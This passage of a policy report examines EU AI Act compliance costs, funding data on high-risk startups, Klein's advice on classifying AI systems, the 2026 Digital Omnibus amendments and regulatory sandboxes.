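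Some of these assumptions understate the cost of compliance and others overstate it. The researchers valued staff time at €32 an hour, which most experts at their workshop thought too little for AI specialists. They also left out the cost of entering the market late. But they assumed that outside bodies would audit the company and review its documents, which accounts for roughly €60,000 to €88,000 of the total for a 50-person company. Under the final Act, most providers of Annex III systems assess themselves and could avoid much of that expense. Small companies can also submit simplified technical documentation, and the Omnibus extended this option to somewhat larger firms, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

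The 2022 survey is not an independent check on the official cost estimate, because the questionnaire showed companies the official ranges just before asking for their own figures. The answers seem to support the estimate. Of the 63 companies that gave a cost, half named a sum between €160,000 and €330,000, and nearly 20% expected to pay more. The questionnaire also presented the €193,000 to €330,050 range as the cost for a 50-person company, although the researchers had calculated it for a company with 100 employees and had excluded annual running costs.

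A public dispute over these numbers began soon after the Commission proposed the Act. Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, predicted in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) that the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost 20%. In the press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, he wrote that a typical small or mid-sized firm with a high-risk system would pay up to €400,000.

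CEPS, the Brussels think tank that had led the Commission's study, objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), mainly because Mueller had apparently applied a 17% compliance cost to all spending on AI. CEPS had assumed that only 10% of systems would be high-risk and that many companies already did part of what the law required. Its objection to the €31 billion estimate is strong.

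CEPS was less convincing when it called Mueller's figure of €400,000 for a single company too high. It suggested that he had added the annual costs to the set-up costs, but the European Commission's study also adds them, for a total of €264,400 to €401,450 for a 100-person company without a quality system. Mueller's figure is close to the top of that range, so his mistake was to present it as typical.

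According to WIRED magazine's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff thought it "misleading" to include the cost of a quality system in the estimates, because most companies making AI already had one. This may be true of device manufacturers, but according to the Commission's own study, smaller firms are less likely to have one. For a young software startup, the higher estimates are more relevant. Mueller also told WIRED that the debate depended on what fraction of AI systems would be high-risk, and the startup study leaves that fraction uncertain.

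### Whether investors have pulled back

In 2022, the investors predicted that high-risk startups would find it harder to raise money and would receive lower valuations. In the 2026 study, high-risk startups had raised an average of €7.16 million, more than the €5.66 million of low-risk startups but less than the €8.73 million of those with transparency obligations. These figures may not contradict the prediction, because a few very well-funded companies pull the averages up. The medians lie between €1.42 million and €2.42 million, depending on the class.

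These figures are only weak evidence for or against the prediction, mainly because of their timing. The appliedAI Institute for Europe took them from the Dealroom database and its own records in July 2024, the month before the Act entered into force. They show all the capital a startup had ever raised, so they include money that investors committed before the law was final and, for older companies, before the Commission proposed it. A fall in new investment could barely change these totals.

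The Institute also removed startups from the sample if they had gone into liquidation or moved their headquarters out of Germany, two of the outcomes that critics of the Act feared. The risk classes also differ in more than regulation. Medical startups, for example, may need more capital than marketing startups regardless of what the AI Act requires. The authors call the finding purely descriptive and warn against reading it as evidence of investors' willingness to fund high-risk AI.

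A better test would follow new funding rounds from 2024 onwards and compare high-risk with low-risk startups in the same sector, inside and outside the EU. Even then, the effect might take time to appear, because the high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The estimated first-year compliance cost for one product equals roughly 9% to 22% of everything the median startup in the 2024 data had raised, although many startups have fewer than the 50 employees that the estimate assumes.

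## Klein's advice to companies and lawmakers

Klein advises companies to determine an AI system's risk class before they spend much money on the system, and to recheck it whenever the system or its use changes. He has asked lawmakers to make this easier by giving companies more time, better information and lighter duties. The Digital Omnibus on AI set the high-risk deadlines he wanted, but it met most of his other requests only in part or not at all.

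### Companies that build AI

The 2023 study that Klein and Andreas Liebl wrote for appliedAI gives the fullest version of the advice. The advice would apply, for example, to a hypothetical software company that wants to build a tool for assigning shifts to warehouse workers.

Klein and Liebl recommend classifying a system early, because a high-risk class adds cost and may make the product not worth building. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a shift planner that considers only who is available and who holds a forklift licence should fall outside the high-risk class. If it gives the best shifts to the fastest workers, it is probably high-risk, and the Article 6(3) exemption cannot apply because the software profiles individuals. The company can drop that feature before development starts, but later it might have to rebuild the product or take on all of a provider's duties.

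The classification should involve people with technical, legal, commercial and user perspectives, since each may know something that changes the answer. Engineers know which data the planner uses, and warehouse managers know whether anyone overrides its rosters. The sales team knows how the planner is advertised, which partly defines its intended purpose under the Act. If the company advertises that the planner rewards the best workers, it will struggle to argue that performance plays no role.

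For larger investments, Klein and Liebl advise having a lawyer confirm the result and consider likely later versions. The company should therefore ask about the speed-based feature even if it doesn't plan to add it until next year. It should also reclassify the planner before releasing any update that changes what the software does.

The study also suggests focusing on systems with high strategic value and a low risk class. It lists production, logistics, and research and development among the areas with few high-risk systems. That is more optimistic than its results, which left the risk class of more than half of the systems in each of these areas unclear. A company that follows the advice too strictly may give up useful software, such as a recruitment tool, that could have met the requirements at a reasonable cost.

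### Companies that buy AI

Buyers depend on what the vendor discloses, so Klein and Liebl tell them to ask what risk class the system is in and whether that class stays the same in their own situation. A supermarket chain considering the shift planner should ask which data about its workers the software will use.

The buyer should also work out who approves the system, who uses it every day and who is affected by its results, and inform all of them early. In the supermarket, these might be the head of personnel, the shift managers and the staff on the roster. The buyer needs to know a deployer's duties under the Act.

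Finally, it should discuss any new use with the provider beforehand. If the supermarket later adds each cashier's scanning speed to the planner, it could turn a low-risk system into a high-risk one and legally become its provider.

These steps are sensible, but they rely on the vendor's honesty and competence. Vendors have a commercial reason to describe their products as low-risk, and a buyer can rarely inspect the software. In 2026 Klein proposed a legal duty that would partly solve this problem.

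### The Risk Classification Database

Companies can compare their own system with others in a free public database. It contained 641 systems by September 2024, according to the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* (2024), a slide presentation that lists Klein as the contact. Klein contributed the classifications of the 106 systems from the 2023 study. The other 535 come from a separate 2023 study by Hauer, Krafft and colleagues at the University of Kaiserslautern.

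Almost three in ten systems are high-risk, and about one in ten has an unclear risk class. Product safety laws are relevant to 147 systems, many of them medical devices, and Annex III is relevant to 75. The transparency obligations apply to 68 of the 466 systems checked for them, usually because the system interacts directly with people.

appliedAI classed 42 of its 106 systems (40%) as unclear, which leaves about 20 unclear cases among the university's 535 (roughly 4%). The university's sample may have been easier, since a medical device is often simpler to classify than a fraud detector, or its researchers may have been more willing to decide. Users should therefore check which team classified an entry before relying on it.

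The Institute acknowledges that the classifications date from 2023 and do not account for the Article 6(3) exemption, that many descriptions lack detail, and that the sample is weighted towards Germany. It also says that the database excludes AI for particular industries such as medicine, which cannot be right given the number of medical devices it contains. This caveat appears to come from the 2023 study, where it was accurate.

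For a company, the missing explanations are a bigger problem. The Institute suggests finding a similar system and checking whether the reasoning applies, but only the high-risk and unclear entries include any reasoning. The database is still useful as a warning. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk classification database* lists a tool that monitors employees' performance and engagement as high-risk, which should alert the developer of software that plans shifts based on how fast employees work. A low-risk entry is less reassuring because it has no explanation and predates the final law.

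### Training and other support

The Bavarian AI Act Accelerator, which Klein manages, offers training, tools and events. The Institute also publishes the AI Act Compliance Journey, a chart of the whole process that shows companies what to do next.

Klein teaches some of the courses himself. In his 2025 slides for the appliedAI Institute for Europe, he suggests that companies plan staff training around four questions:

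- Which AI systems does the company use?
- What are their risk classes?
- Which employees or customers interact with them?
- Is the company a provider or a deployer?

Klein also tells companies to document the training. The questions are a good starting point for compliance in general, because a company needs to know which systems it has before it can classify them.

The appliedAI Initiative, the Institute's parent company, sells more extensive help. On its *Trustworthy AI* service page, it offers to map a company's AI risks, assign responsibilities and set up risk management that takes account of ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI. It also offers to help engineers build in logging and human oversight. The page does not attribute these services to Klein.

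The same page advertises a 45-minute course that "fulfills Art. 4", the Act's rule on AI literacy. That is doubtful as a general claim, because Article 4 requires companies to consider what their staff already know and how they will use the AI. A shift manager and the engineer who trains the model need to learn different things. However, appliedAI also sells courses for specific roles.

There appears to be no published evidence that the database, the Accelerator or the courses make compliance cheaper, faster or more accurate. The closest evidence is Schnitzer and colleagues' 2025 test of a different classification tool, in which explanations and practical examples helped users. The Accelerator could test its work by recording how long companies take to classify a system and how often a lawyer later disagrees with the classification.

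### The 2026 position paper

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Four months later, while Parliament and the member states were still working on the proposal, Klein, Niemeyer, Deo and two colleagues set out the Institute's position in *Input on the AI Omnibus* (2026). The table compares their main requests with the law that took effect on 27 July 2026.

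| Request | Adopted law |
|---|---|
| High-risk duties from 2 December 2027 (Annex III) and 2 August 2028 (Annex I) | The same dates |
| Marking of AI-generated content and disclosure of deepfakes from 2 February 2027 | Both from 2 August 2026, but generators already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add marking |
| Older high-risk systems can stay on sale, with the details written into Article 111 | Granted, but some of the details are only in a recital |
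| Providers using the Article 6(3) exemption explain their reasons to prospective deployers instead of registering | Shorter registration, and no duty to inform deployers |
| Specific relief for smaller providers, deployers and public bodies | Relief mainly for providers |
| No AI literacy duty, or no fines merely for a lack of training | A weaker duty, with penalties still possible |
| New deadlines now, other reforms later | Both in the same law |

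**Deadlines.** Klein and colleagues argued that companies could not prepare because technical standards and the Commission's guidance on classification were late. Many member states had also not appointed the authorities and outside assessors that the Act requires. They wanted fixed dates because tying the deadlines to the publication of standards would leave companies unsure when they had to comply. Parliament also backed fixed dates that month, by 569 votes to 45, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. There is no sign that the Institute's paper decided the vote.

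On transparency, the paper asked for a general delay rather than the proposed six-month grace period for existing generators. But the final law shortened the grace period to four months and gave deployers no extra time to label deepfakes. Klein and colleagues had warned that deployers lacked both a clear definition of a deepfake and suitable labelling tools. The Commission has since published guidelines, and a voluntary code of practice on marking is available, according to the law firm COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

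A company that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, unless the design changes significantly. A speed-based shift planner that goes on sale in November 2027 could stay outside the high-risk rules for years, although frequent software updates may make that unlikely. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

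Klein and colleagues defended this rule by saying that manufacturers of older products had already shown that they protect health and safety. This is a good argument for lifts and medical devices, which had to pass checks under product law, but not for most Annex III software. A hiring tool has usually passed no such check, and the main danger is that it treats applicants unfairly.

The proposed duty to explain an exemption would have required vendors to justify a "not high-risk" label without being asked, which would have strengthened the advice to buyers. Klein and colleagues also suggested encouraging deployers to report providers that repeatedly misclassify their systems.

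The proposal's weakness is that it would have replaced registration in the public EU database, so job applicants, journalists and researchers would have lost a way to find out which systems claim an exemption. The authors say only that registration arguably costs more than €100 per system, which does not show how much companies would have saved without it.

Lawmakers kept the register but removed the short summary of the provider's reasons from it. Authorities can still request the full assessment, while buyers have to negotiate for it. Requiring both registration and disclosure would serve buyers and the public better than either measure alone.

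**Smaller organisations.** Klein and colleagues complained of "simplification-washing", which means promising relief without specifying which duties become lighter. The Omnibus only partly addresses this, because it lets small and medium-sized companies simplify parts of their quality management system, but the Commission still has to specify which parts. Companies with partner or linked enterprises don't qualify, which may exclude some startups with a large corporate shareholder.

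Small mid-caps, companies just too large to count as medium-sized, can use simplified technical documentation and face lower maximum fines, but they do not get the simplified quality system that the paper proposed for them. Small deployers and municipalities gain even less, although a new template will let organisations reuse parts of their data protection assessments when assessing effects on fundamental rights.

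**AI literacy.** The original Article 4 required companies to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Klein and colleagues wrote that this requirement had created a "partially fraudulent market" of overpriced courses and led companies to run box-ticking training, but they gave no figures. They preferred to repeal the duty and offer education widely. The amended article requires companies to support their staff's AI literacy but not to guarantee any particular level, and the Commission has to publish practical examples. Member states can still penalize companies that break the amended rule.

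The paper warned that rushed changes to the substance of the law could do more harm than good. Lawmakers nevertheless narrowed the definition of a safety component and moved machinery to Section B of Annex I in the same law that changed the dates. But the paper did not follow its own principle consistently, because its requests on literacy, registration and smaller firms also called for changes of substance.

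### Objections to the delay

The delay mainly harms people whom high-risk systems assess, such as job applicants and borrowers, who must wait 16 months longer for the Act's protections against Annex III systems. Users of Annex I products must wait a year longer. The delay also gives companies more time to put systems on the market under the exception for older designs. This matters most for consumers and workers, who usually cannot choose which software a bank or employer uses.

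Klein and colleagues reply, in effect, that the original date would have brought little protection, because companies would not know how to comply without standards and nobody could enforce the rules without authorities. The European Union gives similar reasons in the recitals of the Omnibus. The argument is strong for technical requirements such as accuracy and robustness.

The case for delay is weaker for duties that need no technical standard, such as an employer's duty to assign a competent person to supervise a hiring tool. Klein and colleagues explicitly supported a delay for providers of high-risk systems, but the Omnibus also postpones the duties of deployers. The paper does not discuss what happens during the delay to the people these systems assess. Data protection law still covers some of the risks but does not replace all of the Act's requirements.

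Delay can also penalise companies that prepared on time. Klein's training slides from July 2025 reported the Commission's position that the deadlines would not move. Four months later, the Commission proposed postponing them. Some companies may now doubt the new dates and put off their preparations again.

Another objection is that more time does not make the rules clearer. A company that cannot tell in 2026 whether its software is a safety component may have the same problem in 2027. Klein and colleagues accept that the rules need work, so they want an evidence-based review of the AI Act together with data protection and sector laws once the deadlines have moved.

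The 2023 study already contained more practical suggestions, including guidance with many examples and a central European portal that would give companies quick, binding answers about unclear cases. The Commission's draft guidelines provide much of this guidance. The portal is still missing, since the Omnibus allows national authorities to advise companies but does not require them to give binding answers. The new deadlines will also apply even if the standards are not ready. The Omnibus states only that the Commission should have the necessary support in place in time.

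### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox could give some companies the individual answers that general guidance cannot. In the appliedAI Institute for Europe's 2025 policy brief *How can AI regulatory sandboxes realise their potential under the AI Act?*, Klein, Lajla Fetic and Demian Niemeyer argue that governments too often treat sandboxes as a quick route to compliance, when the main purpose should be for companies and regulators to learn from each other.

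The authors reviewed the law, compared sandboxes in six places, including Norway, Singapore and the United Kingdom, and spoke to experts. They set out seven conditions for success:

- regulators and companies learn together
- places go to useful, novel systems that raise open legal questions
- authorities decide deliberately how much legal flexibility to allow
- startups get clear timetables and access to data and computing power
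- authorities document and share the lessons
- the responsible regulators coordinate their decisions
- the staff have enough technical, legal and sector expertise

The authority can offer legal flexibility by giving advice on a particular system, promising not to impose certain penalties during the test or, where the law allows it, granting a temporary exemption. The authors want a unit separate from the market inspectors to run the sandbox, so that companies can discuss problems openly.

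A sandbox might help Avisé Labs, a startup interviewed for the brief. It uses an in-ear sensor and a smartwatch to look for signs of deterioration in patients who have left intensive care. It needs data from hospital wards to prove that the system works, but it struggles to find a hospital partner without that proof. A supervised trial could let it collect the data before it has that proof. The other interviewee, from the energy software company Katulu, wants one lead regulator to decide when authorities disagree. Both companies describe what they hope a sandbox would do, so the interviews are evidence of demand for sandboxes rather than of their results.

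The brief's most useful proposal is to admit companies to a sandbox only if they consent to publication of the key findings, with separate sections for confidential information. Under the Act, a report on a sandbox project becomes public only if the company and the authority both agree, so a company could receive public help with a legal question and keep the answer from its competitors. However, some startups might stay away under the proposed rule to protect their trade secrets.

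The Omnibus did not adopt this condition. It requires data protection authorities and other relevant regulators to take part in sandbox projects within their remit, but names no lead regulator. It also lets the EU's AI Office open its own sandbox, with priority for smaller companies. Makers of regulated products such as medical devices can now apply to test high-risk AI in real conditions outside a sandbox, which may help companies like Avisé Labs.

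Progress on sandboxes has been slow. Only Spain had a working AI sandbox in August 2025, according to research cited in the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026). Germany was still simulating one in a pilot project that began that May, according to *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a page by the Bundesnetzagentur, the country's federal network regulator. The Omnibus moved the deadline for national sandboxes from August 2026 to August 2027.

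The European Parliamentary Research Service also warns that companies might choose the country with the most lenient sandbox. The flexibility that Klein and his co-authors favour could increase this risk unless all countries follow similar rules. The Commission consulted on common rules in December 2025. Experts still disagree about whether sandboxes can deliver both innovation and safety, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026).
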